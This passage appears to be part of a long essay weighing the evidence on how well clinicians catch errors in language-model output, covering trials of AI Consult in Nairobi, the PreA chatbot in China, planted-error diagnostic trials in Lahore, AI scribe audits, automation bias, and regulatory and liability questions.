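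Doctors' notes can be poor in busy clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot's reports with specialists' notes on the same patients at two hospitals in western China. Roughly a quarter to a third of the specialists' entries were missing, depending on the part of the note. On a five-point scale, raters gave the chatbot's patient histories an average of 4.73 and the doctors' 2.93. The doctors' average includes blank entries, and their consultations lasted only a few minutes, so it reflects the pressure they work under more than their ability. The reason doesn't matter for the second premise, because the patients get those notes either way.

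None of these figures gives a general value for B. The comparison by Asgari and colleagues is too small, and a quality score can't be converted into a number of serious errors.

### A second reader in Nairobi

The best-known field evidence for tolerance comes from Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested a tool called AI Consult at these clinics. The clinician fills in the electronic record as usual, and each time she moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers advice that she can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that she must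 acknowledge, but she can still keep her plan unchanged.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. After a month of getting used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

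The results also suggest how often clinicians make errors without the tool. Korom and colleagues report that it prevented one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits, or 5.5 per 100. If that was a 16% reduction, clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits. The same calculation gives about 57% for treatment errors. These are errors in care, so the rates can't be used for B, which counts errors in notes. They are also rough, because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Even so, they make it hard to argue that existing care is a safe default.

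But with AI Consult, the clinician writes and the model checks, which is the reverse of the arrangement that the argument for tolerance describes. A hallucinated warning does harm only if the clinician acts on it, and if she ignores a good warning, the patient gets the same care he would have got without the tool. When an AI scribe drafts the note, however, an error stays in the record unless someone removes it. Penda's results are therefore better evidence for using a model to check notes than for using one to write them.

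The benefit also took effort to obtain. During the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance. At the start, about 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and the share fell to 20% among those with the tool. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 without it. Care was rated better, but the usual version of the fourth premise, in which the tool saves time, does not apply to this study.

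OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyze the data and write the paper, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The blinding limits how much this could have affected the ratings. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Better records, similar outcomes

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial to test whether patients benefit. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and a missed diagnosis.

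Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. The results make a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

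Reviewers who read the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. Clinicians also value the tool. In a story from Michigan Public (2026), a clinician named Njeri credits it with prompting her to refer a child whose condition she says she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Defenders of these tools have such cases in mind, but one case can't show how often they occur or how often the tool misleads clinicians.

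The trial provides some evidence on that second question. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the model's red warnings and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They also judged that clinicians responded wrongly to the advice in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Most of the advice was sound, so most of these mistakes must have been failures to act fully on good advice. A clinician who can't reliably recognize good advice may not reliably recognize bad advice either, although the trial did not measure that separately.

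The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no part in the study's design or analysis. This makes the trial more independent than the earlier study, and its finding for patients is less favourable.

The tool may mainly improve the records, which would explain why they got better without clearly better outcomes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers with a three-year diploma examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Academic physicians also compared some of the plans, but without examining the patients.

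The academics preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. Laboratory tests for three common conditions supported the physicians' assessment. The feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative and to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections, but it did not significantly increase the number of cases detected. A reviewer who reads only the record can judge whether the plan fits what the health worker wrote down, but can't know what the health worker failed to notice. The physicians who rated visits for Korom and colleagues also had only the records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look better than it was.

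The Nigerian study also bears on the third premise. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. They did only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the health workers did not filter out the less helpful advice, although they had been trained to treat the model's advice as possibly wrong. Their medical training was much shorter than a doctor's, and they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. They also knew that a physician would treat every patient, which may have made them less careful. The result is a serious problem for the argument when the checker has little training, which is also when the second premise is strongest.

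### A minute saved per patient

The trial by Tao and colleagues is evidence that a model can save time without taking over the doctor's judgement. They tested a chatbot called PreA, which runs on an OpenAI model and interviews patients before they see a specialist. It asks about symptoms and medical history for about three and a half minutes, then writes a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist.

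Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading a chatbot report, 11 seconds longer than on the control group's report, which gave only age and sex. The net saving was about 65 seconds per patient. Patients in the chatbot group also rated communication with the doctor as easier, but they knew which group they were in, so that finding is weaker than the measured times.

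Tao and colleagues also looked for signs that doctors were adopting the chatbot's conclusions. Using 876 notes, they trained a program to tell from a doctor's note whether the patient had used the chatbot, but it did no better than chance. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes also did not differ significantly between the two groups. The doctors' notes usually agreed with the chatbot's reports, but the similarity between the groups suggests that doctors would mostly have reached the same conclusions by themselves.

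This is encouraging, but the design made copying difficult. Tao and colleagues showed doctors the report on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste the text into the record. Most commercial tools put their draft straight into the record, where the easiest thing to do is accept it. The trial shows that doctors can use a model's report without copying it when copying takes work, but it doesn't establish that they noticed the errors in the reports, and 15 seconds is very little time to look for any.

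The time saved also benefits patients only if hospitals use it well. Participating specialists saw about 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside the trial. In an overcrowded hospital, this could let more people get care. But if a hospital responds by raising its targets, doctors could have less time to check each output and would probably catch a smaller share of errors.

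### People will use the tools anyway

Moëll and Sand Aronsson reach a similar conclusion by drawing on harm reduction, the public health approach behind needle exchanges, which tries to make a risky behaviour safer without first requiring people to stop. They argue that patients and clinicians already use language models because the tools are easy to get and seem useful. A ban would be impractical and would lead people to use the tools secretly, outside any safety rules. They conclude that hospitals should provide secure tools, teach staff about the models' limits and make verification mandatory.

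This position compares a supervised tool with a doctor who pastes a patient's details into a public chatbot on her own phone, rather than with a doctor working without AI. Moëll and Sand Aronsson give that use of a chatbot as an example of what to avoid. An approved tool with a mediocre check may well be an improvement on it, so the position doesn't need to assume that the tool's errors are acceptable.

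The argument is persuasive about behaviour that a hospital can't prevent, but much less so as a reason to buy a scribe and install it in every consulting room, because that creates new use. It also relies on verification as heavily as the main argument does, since an approved chatbot is safer mainly if the user checks what it writes, unlike a clean needle from a needle exchange, which is safer whatever the user does next.

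*Risk Stratified Governance for Clinical LLM Use*, an article on the trade site HealthManagement.org, summarizes a more selective proposal by Mohammad, Jimenez-Solem and colleagues (2026). Low-risk functions would need only human sign-off and local controls. Moderate-risk tools would also need staff training and audits, and high-risk tools would also need formal validation and monitoring. Critical-risk applications would be kept out of routine care unless they had strong evidence and regulatory approval. In terms of the formula, the proposal treats the check as sufficient only where the share of serious errors is small.

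### Rules that rely on the check

In the United States, whether software legally counts as a medical device can depend on whether a professional can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies this condition in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. Angus and colleagues report that the FDA had cleared more than 1,200 AI tools by late 2025, most of them for imaging.

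The condition is met if a clinician could check the recommendation, regardless of how often clinicians do so or how many errors they find. Angus and colleagues point out that many AI tools in health care fall outside the FDA's oversight, and that developers often don't have to measure the effects on patients' health. Kenya's regulator likewise decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

The European Union puts more of the responsibility on the developer. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. These requirements reflect the risk that a human overseer will check poorly, but they don't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital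 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidance on AI in health. In its 2021 principles, it said that humans should remain in control of medical decisions, and in its 2024 guidance on models that handle text, images and other data, it warned about automation bias.

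These rules all assign the check to someone, but following them doesn't establish that the third premise is true. A hospital still has to find out how well its own clinicians catch errors.

### When the same error reaches many patients

An important objection to the comparison with human error is that doctors make different mistakes, while every clinician who uses a given model is exposed to the same ones. Suppose a thousand doctors each have an independent 1% chance of making a particular mistake. About ten will make it. Now suppose they all use one model, and there is a 1% chance that the model has learned the mistake and makes it every time. The expected number is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or a thousand. The residual-error formula gives only the average, so it treats these two situations as equal.

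Checking can also fail when a model gives many doctors the same error. A false statement plausible enough to get past one competent doctor will probably get past many others with the same training. A doctor who does catch it corrects one note, with no way of knowing that colleagues elsewhere are signing notes with the same mistake.

The first part of the reply is that human errors are less independent than the objection assumes, because doctors learn from the same teachers and pick up the same habits. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians in the control group made the right decision about antibiotics for only 46% of patients with a fever. The tool did not improve this, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest the reason may be that giving antibiotics for fever is so ingrained. Such habits can also pass into a model. When Tao and colleagues trained a version of their chatbot on recordings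 of local consultations, it gave no diagnosis in 30% of simulated cases and failed to suggest necessary tests in 39%, much as the clinicians in the recordings had done.

Second, a shared error is easier to correct once someone has found it. While testing AI Consult, Penda discovered that acknowledging one red warning could set off another about a section the clinician had not finished writing. Engineers changed the software, which fixed the problem for every user at once. Changing the habits of a hundred clinicians through training would take longer. Clinicians also rated the model's responses. About 13% of the ratings were negative in the first two weeks, while staff were still revising the model's instructions, and 4% to 7% were negative in later weeks.

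This advantage exists only where someone collects the errors and looks for patterns. Angus and colleagues mention a sepsis alert system that came into use without a peer-reviewed evaluation and turned out to miss many cases and raise many false alarms. Doctors who review one output at a time would struggle to spot such a fault. A hospital that relies on the comparison with human error needs to pool its clinicians' corrections as well as require their signatures.

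## Do clinicians catch the errors when they check?

Clinicians catch some of the errors in a model's output and miss many others. In the studies that come closest to measuring a catch rate, they caught from under a quarter to nearly nine-tenths of the errors. Much of that range reflects differences between tasks, but some of it comes from weaknesses in how people supervise machines, which psychologists studied in aviation long before language models existed.

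### Why reviewers miss errors

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They traced automation bias to the way people divide their attention. People were most likely to skip an independent check when they had a lot to think about. A doctor with a full waiting room, for example, may not check a machine that usually works.

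Careful review conflicts with the purpose of a tool meant to save time. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that hospitals often introduce AI tools to reduce clinicians' mental workload, but that clinicians may get this benefit only by reviewing the output less carefully. AHRQ also warns that a doctor who already suspects a diagnosis may check a draft less closely if it agrees with her. If she has no firm idea, a plausible suggestion from the model may stop her from considering rarer conditions.

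People also remember what they have produced better than what they have only read. According to AHRQ, doctors who use an AI scribe may therefore recall less about a patient than if they had written the note. Their own memory of the conversation is one of the main safeguards when they review the draft, and this weakens it.

Mistakes are harder to spot in fluent text because it lacks the cues that help readers notice them. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology clinic that used an AI scribe in Dutch. The software turned pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, into "plantenzorg", which means plant care. It recorded the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient reported no fun. A doctor who reads those lines is unlikely to sign them. But the clinic also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiologist's draft, after a patient had described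 their history of cancer. That line reads normally, so a reader will notice the error only by asking who gave the advice.

People defer to a machine more when its output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. There is little good evidence that having the software explain itself helps. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

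In ordinary care, clinicians have missed errors made by much older technology. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious diseases, cites a study of electrocardiograms that the machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, even though a trained reader can check it directly against the trace. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

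### Why a better model can be harder to supervise

A reviewer's attention also declines when the errors they are watching for are rare. This effect, called vigilance decrement, is strongest with reliable systems. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, or about one in every 68. If each note had 40 sentences, a doctor would read fewer than two notes for every hallucination and about four for every major one. If a new model hallucinated at a tenth of that rate, the doctor would read about 17 notes for every hallucination and nearly 40 for every major one.

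Fewer errors could still remain, even if the doctor reads less carefully. Suppose a new model makes 1/k as many errors as the old one, and the catch rate changes from c to c′. More errors will get through than before only if

1 − c′ > k(1 − c)

If reviewers caught 80% of the old model's errors, 20% got through. A new model that makes a tenth as many errors would leave fewer in place even if reviewers stopped reading, because its total would be half the number that used to get through. But if the new model only halves the number of errors, more will get through than before once the catch rate falls below 60%. A modest improvement is therefore more dangerous than a large one if clinicians check less carefully because of it.

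A better model can make clinicians' checks less effective by lowering their attention. For example, a hospital may still assume that its clinicians catch 80% of errors when they now catch only 30%, and it won't learn this from the notes they sign. How far attention falls when clinicians review AI notes is an open question, because the theory comes from research on other automated systems.

Long use of AI may also erode the skill that checking requires. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. After AI assistance became routine, doctors found an adenoma in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods, so something other than AI use may have caused the drop.

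### Planted errors in Lahore

The most direct test with a language model was a randomized trial by a team in Lahore, Pakistan. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

The 44 participants were physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. For 22 physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other 22 received unmodified recommendations.

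Participants could choose whether to use the advice, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each, and the recommended next steps.

| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
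|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These are averages over all six cases, but only three of them included flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large, or 28 points in reasoning and 37 points in the top diagnosis. Since some physicians never looked at the advice, those who did probably lost more.

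Every group in the trial had AI advice, so the trial does not show that flawed advice is worse than no advice. The control group's advice had no planted errors and presumably helped. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis by herself and also misses it with the flawed advice adds to the gap between the groups, although the model did not mislead her. The 14 points therefore combine the harm of wrong advice with the loss of right advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a university's announcement of a talk, wrongly describes the drop as relative to unassisted physicians.

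In a separate trial mentioned in the same announcement, training in AI literacy raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points, so training may be well worthwhile. All the participants in Lahore had received it, so their results can't show how much it protected them, but they do show that the protection was far from complete.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

An earlier experiment, which Sánchez also reviews, compared clinicians with different amounts of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what appeared to be an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system and made its suggestion wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms.

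| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were within three percentage points of each other in accuracy. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. A hospital that assessed its radiologists only while the software was working well therefore couldn't tell which of them would catch its errors.

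Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments like these as a source of hypotheses rather than proof. He compares them with MASAI, a Swedish trial in which more than 100,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Radiologists can be misled by wrong suggestions and still do better overall with a system that is usually right.

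### When the errors are the model's own

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in a good product. Half of the treatment group's cases in Lahore had a planted error, as did 30% of the mammograms. Planting errors could bias the results in either direction. People who keep seeing errors may become suspicious and catch more than they would at work. But researchers choose errors they expect to be persuasive, and a model's ordinary errors may be easier to spot.

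Written cases also differ from real ones because the doctor can't examine the patient or order another test when something seems odd, and nobody suffers if she is wrong. The samples are small too, and the number of errors matters as much as the number of people. The Lahore study used three flawed recommendations, so its result may depend heavily on how convincing those three were.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used errors a model made on its own instead of planting them. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with links to its sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change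 their own answers.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

This average combines very different results, depending on whether the physicians thought the sources supported CORA's wrong answer. When they thought none did, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). Comparing an answer with its sources is therefore a good defence when it reveals a mismatch, but it can mislead when a source only seems to support the answer, which is the danger with an unsupported citation.

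The comparison rests on 48 decisions, so the percentages are imprecise. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign the citations at random. An error that is persuasive even without a citation may both change a physician's mind and make a source look more supportive than it is, in which case removing the citation would not have helped much. Unlike most clinicians, these physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the model's. Someone who sees the model's answer first may find it harder to resist.

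The most reassuring figures come from pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without PulmoFoundation, a model that reads microscope slides. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so the model turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one only 12 times.

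The model's advice led to little harm, with only 12 new errors in more than 5,000 observations. But the pathologists did poorly at catching its mistakes, disagreeing with at most 27 of the 120 wrong predictions (22.5%). This is probably because the model tended to fail on cases that pathologists also found hard. A reviewer helps most when her weaknesses differ from the model's, but we can't assume that they do.

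Other studies suggest that clinicians can usually tell wrong advice from right to some extent. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of research on decision-support software, found that wrong advice often lowered performance, but that people agreed with it less often than with correct advice. Experts and more self-confident people were harder to mislead. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. So a clinician can doubt a recommendation and accept it anyway, perhaps because finding the error would take too long. The paper contrasts its findings with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI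 advice of any kind.

### Drafted notes and patient messages

Most clinicians now encounter language models through drafts, and correcting a draft is a different task from diagnosing a case with AI advice. One of the best results for human review comes from older dictation software. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. But speech recognition often produces nonsense that readers notice, so reviewers may catch fewer errors in a language model's fluent sentences. In one simulation, clinicians also needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft from an AI scribe, which would use up much of the time the tool saves.

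Reviewers also miss many omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects published figures. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions, which the paper treats as an optimistic upper limit. In another, twelve radiologists looked for missing words in text and caught only 61.8% on average, with individual results ranging from 42% to 92%. Their task was easier than noticing a missing fact, because a sentence with a missing word itself provides a clue. Given the range of results, a hospital can rely far more on a sign-off from the best of these radiologists than on one from the worst.

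Most of the evidence from everyday use is self-reported by clinicians. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who were using AI scribes. Forty-four per cent said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. Forty-one per cent said they corrected nearly all of it, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. Errors were more common when several people were in the room or the patient had a complicated history.

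These answers can't show what share of errors doctors catch. A doctor who corrects only a tenth of her notes may have a more accurate scribe, have simpler patients, or check less carefully than a colleague who corrects more. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, which reports a two-month American pilot in 2024, has the same problem. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes but formally evaluated only 356 (4.7%), and these were drafts from their own consultations.

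Clinicians who check AI notes without help may miss many errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a company's study of its own scribe, in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. If every automated finding were a real error, the clinicians would have identified about a quarter of the faulty notes. However, the automated reviewer was designed to be more sensitive, so a doctor might reasonably dismiss some of its findings.

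Clinicians seem to reject many drafted replies to patients but rely on the ones they keep. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* describes a study in which physicians considered 58.3% of GPT-4's drafts fit to send without editing. If left unedited, 7.1% of the drafts could have put the patient at risk and 0.6% could have risked death, most often because they failed to tell the patient to seek care at once. The replies physicians edited were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies physicians wrote themselves. The drafts had evidently shaped what physicians thought a reply should contain, which makes a missing warning easy to overlook.

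Clinicians leave many drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined computer logs for 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so it also gave staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found low use in other pilots and reported that clinicians had to edit nearly all drafts before sending them. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, in which the drafts often missed clinical context. The editing shows that clinicians read the drafts, but none of the three sources reports how many errors remained in the messages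 they sent.

### Who answers for a missed error?

Results like these have led several doctors and scholars to argue that hospitals and regulators rely too heavily on clinicians to catch AI errors. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (*JAMA*, 2024) that human vigilance is too unreliable to be the main protection, and suggest designing systems that help people stay alert.

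*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) argues that requiring clinicians to approve AI output moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The requirement relies on clinicians being able to detect the errors of a complex system whose workings they can't see, while already caring for patients at the limits of their time and attention.

In one example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what she judges to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the tool's result, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right.

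Legal risk might lead a sensible doctor to follow the tool even when she thinks it is wrong. She can easily defend an unnecessary biopsy that the software recommended, but would find it very hard to justify missing a cancer it had flagged. Her behaviour would look like automation bias to an observer, but more training would not change it.

Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers describe the same problem in a *JAMA Health Forum* article that Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* summarizes. Doctors can err by relying on bad AI advice or by ignoring good AI advice, and the software gives them little help telling which is which. They call this burden on doctors almost superhuman. They also cite research in which people consistently judged the physician more liable for a bad outcome involving AI than the hospital, the vendor or the regulator. This research measured public opinion, which may influence juries but does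 not determine the law.

The objection has less force for drafted notes. A doctor who was in the room knows better than any developer what the patient said, so it seems fair that *Transforming Cardiology with AI* holds her fully responsible for what she signs. Half of the British GPs who used scribes said they were slightly concerned about the legal risk. But a doctor can't be expected to know how often the scribe fails or in which parts of the note, and a vendor or hospital is much better placed to find out.

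### Warnings, narrower checks and systems that work alone

The Lahore team tested a practical answer to one of the critics' complaints in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-5.1, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

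The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to large. We can't conclude that the warnings recovered half of the 14 points lost in the first trial, because the two trials had different models and different control groups. The physicians received both kinds of information together, so it is also unclear whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything.

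A traffic light lets reviewers focus on a few outputs instead of checking everything equally closely, but it depends on the other models detecting the error. They may do this well when a researcher has replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one, yet give a green light to a natural error that several models share. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up most of their right answers when a source seemed to support the model, and a mistaken green light could plausibly have the same effect.

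Another answer is to give clinicians less to check. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wants regulators and hospitals, as a short-term measure, to define clear, limited tasks for clinicians and support them with training and monitoring. Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers similarly want hospitals to provide checklists, track outcomes, and tell doctors where a tool has worked or failed.

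Audits can show what such a checklist should include. Fox and colleagues, at the company Composo, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had an AI model look for errors in the 565 resulting draft notes. The same model and a second one from another developer then tried to refute each of the more important findings. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes, but in a sample of notes the figure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the reviewing models were. The errors were concentrated in allergies and medicines, invented details about the patient's identity, and physical examinations that had not happened. On one telephone call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the draft contained an examination section describing the patient's rash.

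A doctor with one minute to review a draft would do better to check those parts than to skim the whole note, but she may then stop checking the rest. The checklist will also go out of date when the vendor changes the model, so a hospital would need to repeat the audit after each major update.

In the long term, Price proposes to stop relying on constant review. He wants the FDA to have developers test some systems with minimal oversight by clinicians, so that approval depends on how well the system performs alone. After approval, experts would check random samples of the system's work. Clinics with few doctors would benefit most, because they most need help and are least able to supervise it.

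Software can already do at least one narrow task without a specialist checking its work. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes of software that looks for eye damage caused by the disease. No specialist reviewed the images at the clinic. The software detected 87.2% of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without damage, which met the targets agreed with the FDA. But it checks for one condition in one kind of image, and researchers can establish the right answer for each patient, whereas a clinical note contains dozens of separate claims about a conversation.

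Some evidence suggests that human review also adds less than people expect on broader tasks. In a randomized trial that Sánchez cites, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access must have passed over much sound advice. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which AI did improve physicians' performance, but again the combination was not clearly better than the model alone. These were written cases, in which somebody had already gathered and selected the relevant facts. With a real patient, that work is much of what a doctor contributes. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarizes a 2026 article by Rodman and Zwaan, who therefore argue for testing the clinician and the model together, in the setting where they will work.

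Price's own examples also show why people need to keep monitoring algorithms. An algorithm for detecting pneumonia performed well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others because it had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings. Local spot checks could reveal such a failure, but they need to be large. If auditors find no serious errors in n randomly chosen outputs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show at the same confidence level that fewer than one output in a thousand has a serious error, they would need to check about 3,000 outputs and find none.

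Spot-checking takes a lot of expert time, though far less than reading every output, and an auditor with the source open and no patient waiting should find more errors than a doctor between appointments. But a spot check only measures the error rate and leaves the errors in every output that nobody sampled. It can therefore replace routine review only where a system's unchecked output is already good enough to use. The scribes that Fox and colleagues audited do not yet meet that standard, because they made serious errors in important parts of the note, such as allergies and medicines.

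## Why do invented citations still reach the courts?

More than three years after *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers still file briefs that cite invented cases, though these should be among the easiest errors to catch. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists by searching for its volume and page number, without understanding the argument it is supposed to support.

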